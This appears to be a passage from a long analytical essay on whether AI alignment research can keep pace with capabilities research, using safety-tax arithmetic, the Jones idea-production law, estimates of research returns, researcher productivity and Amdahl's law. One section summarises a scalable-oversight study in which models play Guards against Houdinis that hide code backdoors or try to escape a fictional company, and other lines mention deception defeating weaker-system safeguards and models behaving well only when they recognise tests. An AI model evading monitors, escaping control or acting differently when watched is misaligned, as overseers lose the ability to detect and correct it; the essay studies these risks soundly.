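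Alignment could need new safety work at every stage and still take a shrinking share of inputs. Suppose each tenfold rise in C is a new stage, and every stage takes 10 more units of safety work. The total is 10 units at C = 100 and 30 units at C = 10,000, so the tax falls from 10 percent to 0.3 percent. For the tax to stay at 10 percent, the total has to grow tenfold at each stage. People who think alignment must keep pace with capabilities therefore need a reason why each stage should take so much more work than the one before.

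If the range in Carlsmith's comparison is too small, developers can spend more on safety or hold the frontier where it is until safety work catches up. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would do a lot of the latter, though he has doubts about whether countries can manage it in practice. If the present level is already dangerous, the hazard keeps accumulating while the frontier is held. For that reason, the 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth paper concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive.

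Alignment might take more work as capability grows because more capable AIs call for different methods. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* develops Olah's informal scale into a ranking of the methods that might be enough. At level 1, AI is aligned by default, and at level 2, careful training on human feedback is enough. Level 4 requires AIs that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, and level 6 requires tools for examining a model's internal processes. At level 8, experiments are useless or too dangerous, so researchers need a theory in advance, and at level 10, alignment is impossible.

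The scale mostly describes uncertainty about a single target, AI powerful enough to transform the world. But Martin also thinks it plausible that more capable models need methods from higher levels, and suggests seeing alignment as keeping the state of the art ahead of what the newest models require. In that case the scale is a stepped safety tax function. It ranks the levels but doesn't measure the distances between them, so we can't use it to estimate g. Martin guesses that there are big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. An exponent estimated on models that are easier to align would not predict either jump.

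The sequel, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes a worse possibility at levels 8 to 10. Methods that prevent deception in weaker systems stop working on stronger ones, and much of the apparent progress turns out to be illusory. In the invented example, suppose g is 1 and developers have kept to the 10 percent ratio until C reaches 1,000, which gives them 100 units of safety work. If the next system makes 80 of those units useless, the developers are 80 units short even though they kept to the ratio. They will never catch up at that ratio, because keeping pace with new capabilities takes all their new safety work.

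### Oversight as the capability gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured one part of this problem in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Many plans for aligning very capable AI rely on scalable oversight, in which weaker AIs that people trust supervise stronger ones. The paper studies how well this works as the gap in capability between the two grows. The researchers had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to get round it. They used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten games out of eleven. As a rough measure of general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

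| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard improves, Houdini hardly changes | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | Both improve, Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Houdini improves, Guard barely | 10.0% |
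| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guard improves, Houdini hardly changes | 9.4% |

The percentages come from fitting curves to the game results and applying them to nested oversight, which covers the gap with a chain of handovers like the one Bowkis and colleagues describe. Smaller steps make each handover safer but require more handovers. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point edge over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both improve at the same rate. By Engels and colleagues' formula, nested oversight then succeeds across a 400-point gap 50 percent of the time in one step, 58 percent in two and 52 percent in four.

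Oversight is even less likely to succeed when the target system is stronger relative to the starting overseer. If trusted overseers don't become more capable while frontier systems do, each advance in those systems makes oversight harder.

The prospects are better if the overseers improve too. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, general ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini, so the fitted lines imply that oversight gets easier as both players improve, as long as the gap between them stays the same. In Backdoor Code, oversight gets harder. Stronger Houdinis produced working backdoors more often in that game, but they were no better at getting those backdoors past a Guard.

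The experiment does not give a value for g, because Engels and colleagues changed the models but kept the oversight methods the same, and did not measure how much research it would take to regain a lost margin. The Guards improved because capabilities research had produced better models, at no cost to the safety budget. The games were also much simpler than real oversight. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person, and a model that can play an escaping AI in a game may be unable to escape in practice.

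A company might also have enough capacity to oversee its AIs but skip oversight to save time or money. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight people achieve. Automating the research could widen or narrow this gap, depending on how it changes the need for oversight and the capacity to provide it.

### If methods carry over

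Those who expect the requirement to level off can point to methods that keep working as models grow, such as those Chen and colleagues' AI agents found. In the easy part of Martin's scale, developers can handle failures much as software engineers handle bugs, by testing, collecting reports and fixing what they find, if AI does not advance too fast for them to keep up.

If the work needed for alignment has stayed flat as capability has grown, that is weak evidence that it will stay flat. Even if difficulty jumps at some level of capability, methods will carry over well between models below that level. Tests across larger capability gaps are more informative, especially if the gap includes the point at which models become able to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Martin expects good behaviour to stop being sufficient evidence of alignment once models have that ability.

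Methods that carry over still cost something to apply. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that this cost could be small, because developers could reserve expensive, very safe agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such agents cost 20 times as much as ordinary ones and handled 1 percent of the work, the total bill would rise by 19 percent. Using them for every task would multiply the bill by 20. The saving depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, which may be hard if an AI can do harm during routine work.

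In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the safety tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks the tax is low for AIs about as capable as people, because they have few ways to threaten humanity. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier AIs will probably have worked out much of the general theory of how to align it. He is not very confident of this, and it assumes that people get through the middle period with AIs they can trust to do the work.

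He places the peak there partly because AI may automate capabilities research sooner than safety research, since progress in capabilities is easier to measure. A dollar spent on capabilities would then buy more progress than a dollar spent on safety, so the required ratio of safety to capabilities spending would rise even if the alignment problem got no harder.

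## How research effort turns into a rate of progress

A dollar of research buys less progress when the easy discoveries have already been made, or when many people are trying to make the same discovery. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that accounts for both effects. He meant it to describe the productivity of whole economies, but researchers have since applied it to computer chips, crops, medicine and AI. The equation also provides a precise way to state the premise of equal yield, which is vague in the argument from input ratios.

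### The Jones law

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the law as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the level a technology has reached (not the alignment inputs of the earlier algebra). For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes A to be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given ability requires half as much computing power. E is current research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

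The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is usually lower, because teams duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times the effort to go twice as fast. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled earlier estimates of it, and Erdil and colleagues read the result as fairly strong diminishing returns. In Gan's baseline, doubling safety's share of compute speeds up safety learning by about a fifth, which is equivalent to a λ of about a quarter.

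The exponent β describes how much harder ideas get to find as the technology improves. If β is 1, a technology that has become twice as good improves at half the percentage rate for the same effort. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever.

Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research. Suppose that A grows at a constant rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant too, so the drag from a rising A has to cancel the push from rising effort:

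β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of E.

The growth rate of A is therefore r times the growth rate of E. If r is 0.5 and research effort grows by 10 percent a year, the technology improves by about 5 percent a year.

### A field with fifty times the effort

Suppose two fields have the same θ, β and λ and start at the same level of A, but one gets 50 times as much effort. The smaller field then moves at one fiftieth of the larger one's pace if λ is 1, and at about one seventh if λ is 0.5. People who say that alignment must be falling behind are imagining roughly this situation.

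But the smaller field does not stay that slow. The larger field uses up its easy discoveries and runs into harder problems, while the smaller one still has easy discoveries ahead of it. If effort grows at the same rate in both, they end up improving at the same percentage rate. Setting the two growth rates equal gives the gap between them at that point:

A(large) / A(small) = 50^(λ/β) = 50^r.

With r = 0.83, the larger field ends up about 26 times as advanced as the smaller one, but with r = 0.25 it is only 2.7 times as advanced. The input ratio therefore determines how far ahead the larger field is, while the rate of progress depends on how fast inputs grow.

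In a hypothetical example of how the gap opens, effort doubles every year in both fields, r is 1, and the larger field doubles its level every year.

| Year | Gap in level, λ = 1 | Smaller field's growth rate as a share of the larger's, λ = 1 | Gap in level, λ = 0.5 | Smaller field's growth rate as a share of the larger's, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 20 | 40% | 12 | 48% |
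| 10 | 48 | 95% | 35 | 84% |
| 15 | 50 | 100% | 47 | 97% |

The smaller field falls behind during its first decade, and after that it remains far behind but no longer loses ground. How soon it stops losing ground depends on how fast effort grows. Ten doublings take ten years here, but they would take about 165 years in a field whose effort grows by 4.3 percent a year, as research effort in the US economy has since the 1930s.

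We can also describe the final gap as a delay. Once both fields grow steadily, the smaller field is at the level the larger one had reached when the larger field's effort was a fiftieth of what it is now. If effort doubles every year, that was 5.6 years ago, and if it triples every year, 3.6 years ago. The delay is the same for any value of r. If effort grew slowly, the same ratio would mean a delay of many decades.

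A permanent increase in alignment's share of resources would speed the field up at first, but the boost would fade as researchers reached harder problems. Permanently doubling alignment's effort would eventually leave its level 78 percent higher than it would otherwise be if r is 0.83, and 19 percent higher if r is 0.25. To improve faster than capabilities year after year, alignment needs inputs that keep growing faster than capabilities' inputs. A field with a fiftieth of the other's effort can improve faster if its inputs triple every year while the other's double, and it will eventually close the gap.

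These results don't hold if the two fields have different values of r. Suppose r is 0.83 for capabilities and 0.25 for alignment, and effort in both doubles every year. In the long run, capabilities then improve by 78 percent a year and alignment by 19 percent, even if the two budgets are equal. Alignment inputs would have to grow tenfold every year to match the percentage gains in capabilities. If safety requires those gains to match, the elasticity of the safety requirement, g, is 3.3 in this example.

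However, the result for equal parameters does not depend on steady growth. In Erdil and colleagues' exact solution of the equation, A^β rises in proportion to the accumulated total of E^λ. If one field always has a fiftieth of the other's effort, its total is smaller by a factor of 50^λ, however effort changes over time. The level gap therefore still tends to 50^r if AI systems take over the research and effort suddenly accelerates, provided the two fields keep sharing the AI labour in the same proportion.

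### Whether ideas get harder to find

The whole derivation requires β to be above zero. At zero, the smaller field gets no benefit from easier problems and progresses at one fiftieth or one seventh of the larger field's pace for as long as the input ratio lasts. If β is only slightly above zero, the final gap is still enormous. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, it is a factor of about 10^17. A field that tripled its level every year would need more than 35 years to get that far ahead of one that stood still. The argument from input ratios is therefore much stronger if ideas do not get harder to find.

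Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that they are. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided each technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth that each researcher produces has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

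Research productivity can fall quickly even when each gain makes the next only slightly harder. It falls faster in semiconductors than in the whole economy, by 6.8 percent a year against 5.3, yet in the working paper semiconductors have the lowest positive β, at 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the economy. Chips improved by 35 percent a year, so the yearly decline in productivity was spread over many percentage points of progress. Productivity fell quickly because companies expanded research so quickly. An AI company that spends far more each year to get the same yearly gain may therefore still be getting excellent returns.

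There were a few exceptions to falling research productivity. It rose on one measure of cotton research, and in two categories of cancer research it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. If alignment is still at that stage, its β is negative for now, and early work speeds up later work.

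Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute Bloom and colleagues' main finding in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else. They instead count patents for all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose over the period, and so did patents weighted by how often other firms cite them. Among publicly traded companies alone, the unweighted count per dollar fell, so the choice of sample can reverse the trend.

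Fort and colleagues also estimate how a firm's patents respond when it raises its own research spending. A 1 percent increase was associated with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more at the end. These elasticities correspond roughly to λ. At those values, a field with a fiftieth of another's research effort would produce between about a third and a seventh as many ideas, rather than a fiftieth. The estimates do not establish cause and effect, and many important ideas are never patented. However, Fort and colleagues find that firms' patents predict their growth as well as they used to, which is evidence that patents have not simply become more trivial.

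Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, pooled studies of how strongly past knowledge helps create new knowledge. The average effect was slightly below one, which in the Jones law means a β slightly above zero, far below 3.4. Some of these studies measure output in patents and others in productivity, so part of the disagreement about whether ideas get harder to find may come from the choice of measure.

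### Estimates of r

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the effort. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and show that its estimates can be far off. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how many Elo points each new version gains, and Erdil and colleagues convert those gains into the equivalent increase in computer speed. They measure effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day to check proposed changes.

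Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the naive estimate of r is 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted a version of the Jones law with random variation to 255 data points. Their model allows for sudden jumps because Stockfish made a large one in 2020, when it adopted a neural network. The fit gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The naive method is unreliable when λ is low and growth has not reached a steady rate.

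The difference matters a great deal because r is an exponent. With an input ratio of 50 to 1, an r of 0.83 implies a 26-fold gap in level, with a range of 14-fold to 45-fold if r is one standard error lower or higher. The naive estimate of 2.4 implies a gap of about 12,000-fold.

| Technology | Estimate of r | Gap in level at an input ratio of 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, as refitted by Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 (standard error 0.06, assuming λ is above zero) | 2.7 |
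| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | 3.5 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 26 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 (90% interval 0.25 to 3.10) | 68 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 280 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 490 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether logical formulas can be true | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 1,000,000 |

The last four estimates are weak. For each, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for output, the average growth in efficiency over several years, and used the number of authors publishing on the subject as the input. They updated a very broad prior for r on that one figure, so they could not test whether the law fits these fields. Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, gives more weight to Stockfish for this reason in its summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, but still considers it very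 plausible that r is above 1 for software.

Even the Stockfish result may not be causal. If volunteers do more testing when the program looks promising, progress also increases effort, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

The data for the US economy have a different problem. Productivity and the number of researchers have both grown so steadily since 1948 that they are almost perfectly correlated. As a result, 67 yearly observations help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent ones would. The ratio r is easier to estimate if λ is assumed to be above zero, but the data alone cannot rule out that λ is zero and the measured researchers had no effect. Steady growth in AI would create the same difficulty. We could estimate how far behind a small field ends up, but not whether it starts out at a fiftieth or a seventh of the larger field's pace.

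The growth of A is uncertain for AI too. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a 3-fold gain for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold for all stages of development combined, and Ho (2026) estimates 10-fold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining gains grow with scale, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 2.5-fold for the largest. Later stages of training may explain much of the spread. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these stages add another 3-fold gain a year, which would bring the total to 9-fold.

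Cunningham and colleagues use the 3-fold figure. They combine staff and computing power according to what companies spend on each, and assume that this combined research effort also triples every year, which makes r about 1. With the same growth in effort, the lowest of the other estimates would give an r of 0.4 and the highest 2.1. At an input ratio of 50 to 1, the gap in level would be 4-fold with the lowest r and more than 3,000-fold with the highest. Effort may now be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has sped up and efficiency has not sped up to match, r is lower than these estimates.

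### The law of logarithmic returns

An older rule of thumb, that the number of discoveries rises with the logarithm of the resources, gives a different impression of how a small field fares. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached it in *Scientific Progress* (1978) after noting that the resources going into science had grown exponentially while first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt reached the same rule by reasoning about how hard a field's problems are, in a sequel to the essay on problems of unknown difficulty. A field usually contains many separate problems whose difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude. If researchers solve the easiest ones first, each doubling of total resources lets them solve about as many problems as the last.

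The number of new drugs approved in the United States fits this pattern, having grown roughly linearly over time while spending has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt notes that a lack of easy discoveries may not be the only cause. Another example is the experience curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Cotton-Barratt derives this from the logarithmic law by assuming that companies put effort into learning in proportion to their production, and that the effects of breakthroughs multiply, so that if two breakthroughs would each halve the cost, both together cut it to a quarter.

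On this view, Moore's law and the drug industry's troubles could have the same cause. The chip and drug industries both put in exponentially growing resources and get advances at a steady rate. Their results differ because an advance in chips multiplies performance, while an advance in medicine adds one drug.

The same difference affects how far behind a small field looks. If every doubling of total resources produces ten discoveries, a field with a fiftieth of the resources is 56 discoveries behind, and it stays 56 behind as both fields grow. When the larger field has made 1,000 discoveries, the smaller one has made 944 and has nearly caught up in relative terms. But if each discovery improves the technology by 6 percent, the larger field's technology is still 26 times as good. The Jones law with r = 0.83 gives the same gap. The number of discoveries is the better guide if making AI safe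 means solving a list of separate problems, but the level of the technology is better if it means reaching some degree of reliability that each discovery raises by a percentage.

Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the law predicts early in a field's life and lower near its end. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in young ones the number of first-rate contributors rose with the square root of the total. Under a square-root law, a tenfold increase in resources more than triples a field's output, whether it already has 100 discoveries or 1,000. The logarithmic law in the example above would add only 33 discoveries.

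A young alignment field could therefore gain more from extra resources than a mature capabilities field. But by the same law, a field with a fiftieth of the resources would have made only a seventh as many discoveries. Cotton-Barratt also doubts that a count of first-rate contributors measures progress well.

### No unit for progress in alignment

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of r for alignment. The Jones law has three unknown constants, so fitting it requires at least four measurements of A over time, and more if there is random variation. Capabilities researchers can get such measurements by working out how much computing power a given ability requires. Alignment researchers have plenty of test scores, but no agreed way to turn them into a level of technology.

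Rescaling A by a constant, as in converting miles to kilometres, leaves r unchanged, but changing the shape of the scale can change r a lot. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tests. Alignment researchers double their effort and cut this to 5 percent, then double it again and cut it to 2.5 percent. If A is the number of tests per failure, it doubles each time, and the naive estimate of r is 1. If A is the share of tests passed, it rises from 90 to 95 to 97.5 percent, and the estimate is 0.08 for the first step and 0.04 for the second. A field with a fiftieth of the effort would be behind by a factor of 50 on the first scale but, at an r of 0.08, by a factor of only 1.4 on the second.

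The Stockfish estimate avoids this problem because the program's developers had measured what a point of Elo is worth in computing time. By Erdil and colleagues' conversion, 99 Elo points are worth a doubling of computing speed, so a program that rises from 3,000 to 3,099 has doubled its efficiency even though its rating has gone up by only 3.3 percent. Using the rating as A would make r about 20 times smaller, and the result would be meaningless because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Nobody has made an equivalent measurement for a point on an alignment benchmark. Bloom and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem in medicine. They could count the years of life that research saved, but they gave no β for those cases because its value would depend on the units.

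For alignment, A could be measured by the amount of expert checking needed to keep serious failures of a fixed AI system below a fixed rate. Halving the checking would count as doubling A, just as halving the training compute needed for a given level of performance does for capabilities. Researchers could probably measure this for common failures on today's models. For rare and catastrophic failures, they would have to estimate a rate they cannot safely observe. Progress on a fixed system also might not carry over to a more capable one.

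Even with a unit of progress, we would still have to decide which inputs to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of researchers in a new field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. Counting only full-time alignment researchers could therefore show very fast growth in effort, and give a misleadingly low r, if people outside the count produced much of the progress.

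## Talent, research taste and work that cannot be done in parallel

A headcount gives everyone the same weight, so it can mislead if a few exceptional people produce much of a field's progress. It can also mislead if much of the work must be done in sequence, because extra people may then have to wait.

### How unequal researchers are

Scientists differ greatly in how much they publish. According to Lotka's law, the number of authors who write X papers is roughly proportional to 1/X^n, where n is usually about 2. If n is 2, then for every 100 authors with one paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that authors far above the average are common enough to contribute a large share of all papers.

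The exponent n varies between disciplines. In 2022 a forum writer counting AI safety researchers fitted the law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and got 2.3. With that exponent, there are 200 authors of a single post for every author of ten.

Price's law, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963, holds that half of a field's publications come from the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, ten would write half the papers.

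The evidence for Price's law is poor. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's “square root law”*, a paper in the journal Scientometrics, worked out which distribution would satisfy the law exactly and found no empirical support for it as a model of publication counts. Lotka's law generally fits better, and the two can disagree widely. Take Lotka's law with n = 2 and stop at ten papers per author. That gives 155 authors and 294 papers. Price's law says that the top 12 authors should have written half of the papers, but they wrote 28 percent, and it takes the top 32 to reach half. (A few authors with far more than ten papers would raise the top dozen's share.)

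Price's law also can't hold at every scale, as the blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out. Suppose two similar fields have 100 authors each and both obey the law. Ten people in each field write half of its papers, so 20 people write half of the combined total. But the law predicts about 14 for a combined field of 200 authors.

### 400 researchers against 40,000

The forum writer estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. If alignment has 400 researchers and capabilities has 40,000, Price's law implies that 20 people produce half of alignment's output and 200 produce half of capabilities' output. Capabilities would then have 100 times as many researchers as alignment, but only 10 times as many top researchers.

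Price's law describes how a field's output is divided among its researchers but doesn't determine the total, so it doesn't imply that capabilities research gets only ten times as much done as alignment research. If a top researcher produces the same amount in either field, the ratio of total output is 10 to 1, but the other 39,800 capabilities researchers then average only about a tenth as much as the other 380 alignment researchers. That could happen if fields hire the best people first and get much less from everyone they hire later. If the average researcher is instead equally productive in both fields, the ratio of total output is 100 to 1, and each top capabilities researcher produces ten times as much as a top alignment researcher.

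Lotka's law suggests the second ratio, 100 to 1. The forum writer noted that doubling the number of authors at every level of productivity doubles the number of posts. If 5 percent of alignment researchers produce half of their field's output, and productivity is spread the same way among capabilities researchers, then 2,000 capabilities researchers produce half of that field's output, and the ratio between the two groups is still 100 to 1. Unequal productivity therefore narrows the gap between the fields only if the larger field has a smaller proportion of very productive people.

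Unequal output among researchers does make headcount a less reliable guide to a small field's output. In the example, each of the top 20 alignment researchers accounts for 2.5 percent of the field's output on average, as much as 19 researchers outside the top 20 combined. If one of them leaves, headcount falls by 0.25 percent but output falls by 2.5 percent. Losing one of the top 200 capabilities researchers reduces that field's output by only 0.25 percent. Year-to-year changes in alignment's output could therefore depend more on which researchers join or leave than on how many do.

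All of this concerns publications, which are a crude measure of progress. The most important papers may be concentrated among even fewer people than papers in general. But top researchers often depend on colleagues who build their tools and run their experiments, so a field that kept only its top 20 researchers might lose much more than half of its output.

### What better taste is worth

Researchers often attribute these differences to research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, surveyed AI researchers about how much faster algorithms would improve with the taste of the best human researchers than with median taste. The central estimate was 3.7 times.

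If extra people bring diminishing returns, a 3.7-fold speed-up takes far more than 3.7 times as many people. With a λ of 0.5 in the Jones law, it would take almost 14 times the effort. In the example of 400 against 40,000, capabilities research would go ten times as fast as alignment research from the same starting point. If alignment researchers had the best taste and capabilities researchers only median taste, capabilities research would go 2.7 times as fast.

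A difference in taste that large between whole fields is unlikely. In the forecasters' model, a "top" researcher is roughly the best in a thousand, about three standard deviations above the median. If each standard deviation multiplies progress by the same factor, which a survey with 12 responses weakly supports, that factor is about 1.5. Making alignment researchers one standard deviation better on average would still speed up the field as much as multiplying its effort by about 2.4. But nobody seems to have compared taste in the two fields, and capabilities teams can pay a great deal for the best people.

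The 3.7 figure is also an average of opinions. The forecasters say that very little data exists and that it would be better to run an experiment that measures how much results differ when many researchers work separately on the same problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran something close to this in *TasteVal*, although they wanted to compare AI models with people. They created eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist adversarial prompts. A "Researcher", either a person or a model, decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours of total time. Because every Researcher had the same chip and coding agent, differences in the results came mainly from judgement.

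They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then compared how much computing time a model and the baseline needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

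This result doesn't test the survey's 3.7, because it compares a model with the best of a few experts, not top experts with median ones. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the human results varied widely, but each task had too few experts to estimate the spread of taste in a whole field. They did notice that the strongest experts worked differently, first measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignoring any improvement smaller than that.

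The study's results depend heavily on what we count as progress. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time to match the experts, but when it used the full 40 hours, its final score was only 14 percent better. Across all the models, the multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, while final scores rose about fivefold. Good taste can therefore save a lot of compute without producing a much better result, if better results are hard to get.

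Both fields can use the same models, so better AI taste changes their relative progress only if it helps one of them more. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher did not know how its work would be scored, and the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. But if the drop is real, and alignment researchers less often have a clear score to aim at, AI taste currently helps capabilities more.

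The study also assigned every Researcher its problem, so it did not measure skill at choosing problems. That skill may be the part of research taste that alignment needs most, if researchers still disagree about which problems they have to solve.

### Soares on why researchers do not stack

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of skilled people doesn't let it finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a new researcher with a promising vision nearly always heads in a new direction. He sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's research and that of Paul Christiano, another influential alignment researcher, and thinks later arrivals have not sped up either of them. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might double the speed of one of these researchers, but not much more.

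He illustrates the worry with a "crappy toy model" in which every visionary's approach would succeed after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first visionary started, however many others join. If the field grew from one visionary to a hundred, the input ratio would rise a hundredfold but the date would not change.

Soares's evidence is mostly personal. He has watched the field for years and has tried, without success, several ways of getting people who could lead research to work in the same direction. He also cites historical figures such as Newton and Einstein, who opened new directions that others followed later. He thinks this happens because there are a great many possible approaches and few people have an intuition that could guide them to a solution, so two such people rarely share the same intuition.

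A few failed attempts at coordination are thin support for a claim about a whole field. Readers pointed out that such failures are to be expected, because good researchers are often inexperienced managers. The field's culture may also be a cause. Academic journals push authors to build on earlier work, whereas a forum may reward people for inventing their own framework. In that case, better institutions could get researchers to build on each other's work. Famous successes by large teams, such as the Apollo programme, are not good evidence that large teams generally work, because people tend to forget large projects that failed. One reader listed several, including nuclear-powered rockets and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

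### How a serial share limits a field

Soares's toy model is the extreme case in which none of the work can be shared. Amdahl's law, a result from computing that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work that people do with AI, covers the cases in between. Suppose a job would take T years with the present staff, and a fraction s of that time is serial work. If n times as many people divide the rest perfectly, the job takes

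T × (s + (1 − s)/n).

If 40 percent of a ten-year job is serial, the serial steps take four years and the rest takes six. With four times as many people, the rest takes 1.5 years, so the whole job takes 5.5 years. Adding more people cannot bring the total below four years.

| Staff, as a multiple of today's | 10% serial | 40% serial | 80% serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
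| 2 | 5.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Soares's guess that helpers can at most double a visionary's speed corresponds to a serial share of one half. If the serial share is 40 percent, growing the field a hundredfold makes it less than two and a half times as fast. Each doubling helps less than the one before, so the field has no single λ. Doubling today's staff would shorten a ten-year project by three years, but going from 50 to 100 times today's staff would shorten it by only about three more weeks.

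The value of hiring therefore depends on the deadline. If dangerous AI is five years away, a field with this ten-year job can finish in time by growing sixfold. If it is 4.2 years away, the field has to grow thirtyfold, and below four years no amount of hiring is enough. In the earlier calculations about an unknown threshold D, 1,000 people working for ten years counted the same as 10,000 people working for one, which is right only if none of the work is serial.

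This is also why Soares rejects Carey's argument that a project helps if it advances alignment enough relative to capabilities. In another toy model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year chunks, but the other 100 consist of four chunks that each take 25 years from start to finish. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the longer chunks can be finished with one year to spare. A project that brings the date forward by two years makes success impossible, even if it completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

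Soares invented the 25-year figure, and the conclusion depends on it. If the longest chunk took ten years, losing two of the 26 years would do little harm and would be an excellent trade for 900 person-years of finished work. A reader asked whether anyone had tried to estimate the serial share of alignment research, and nobody offered a figure.

Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, in which extra capacity goes into doing a larger job in the same time. Over the ten years, four times the people could do the same four years of serial work and four times as much of everything else, which comes to 2.8 times the original amount of work. If alignment would benefit from many more tests, audits and attempts to break models, large teams are useful even when they can't finish much sooner.

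### Dividing the work and making more attempts

How much alignment research is serial depends on what kind of work it turns out to need. Soares agrees that many people can study existing models' behaviour in parallel, and that a large team with good tools might learn a lot about how a model thinks. He expects the serial part to be theoretical. New concepts often take one person years to develop, and sometimes a field must wait for a generation that grew up with the old concepts to see what is wrong with them.

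One reader replied that machine learning has not needed decades of conceptual groundwork, and that if alignment does, people are probably doomed whatever they do, so they should work as if experiments can solve the problem. This may be sound advice about where to put effort, but it doesn't reduce the share of alignment work that must be done serially, and a forecaster still has to account for futures in which theory is necessary.

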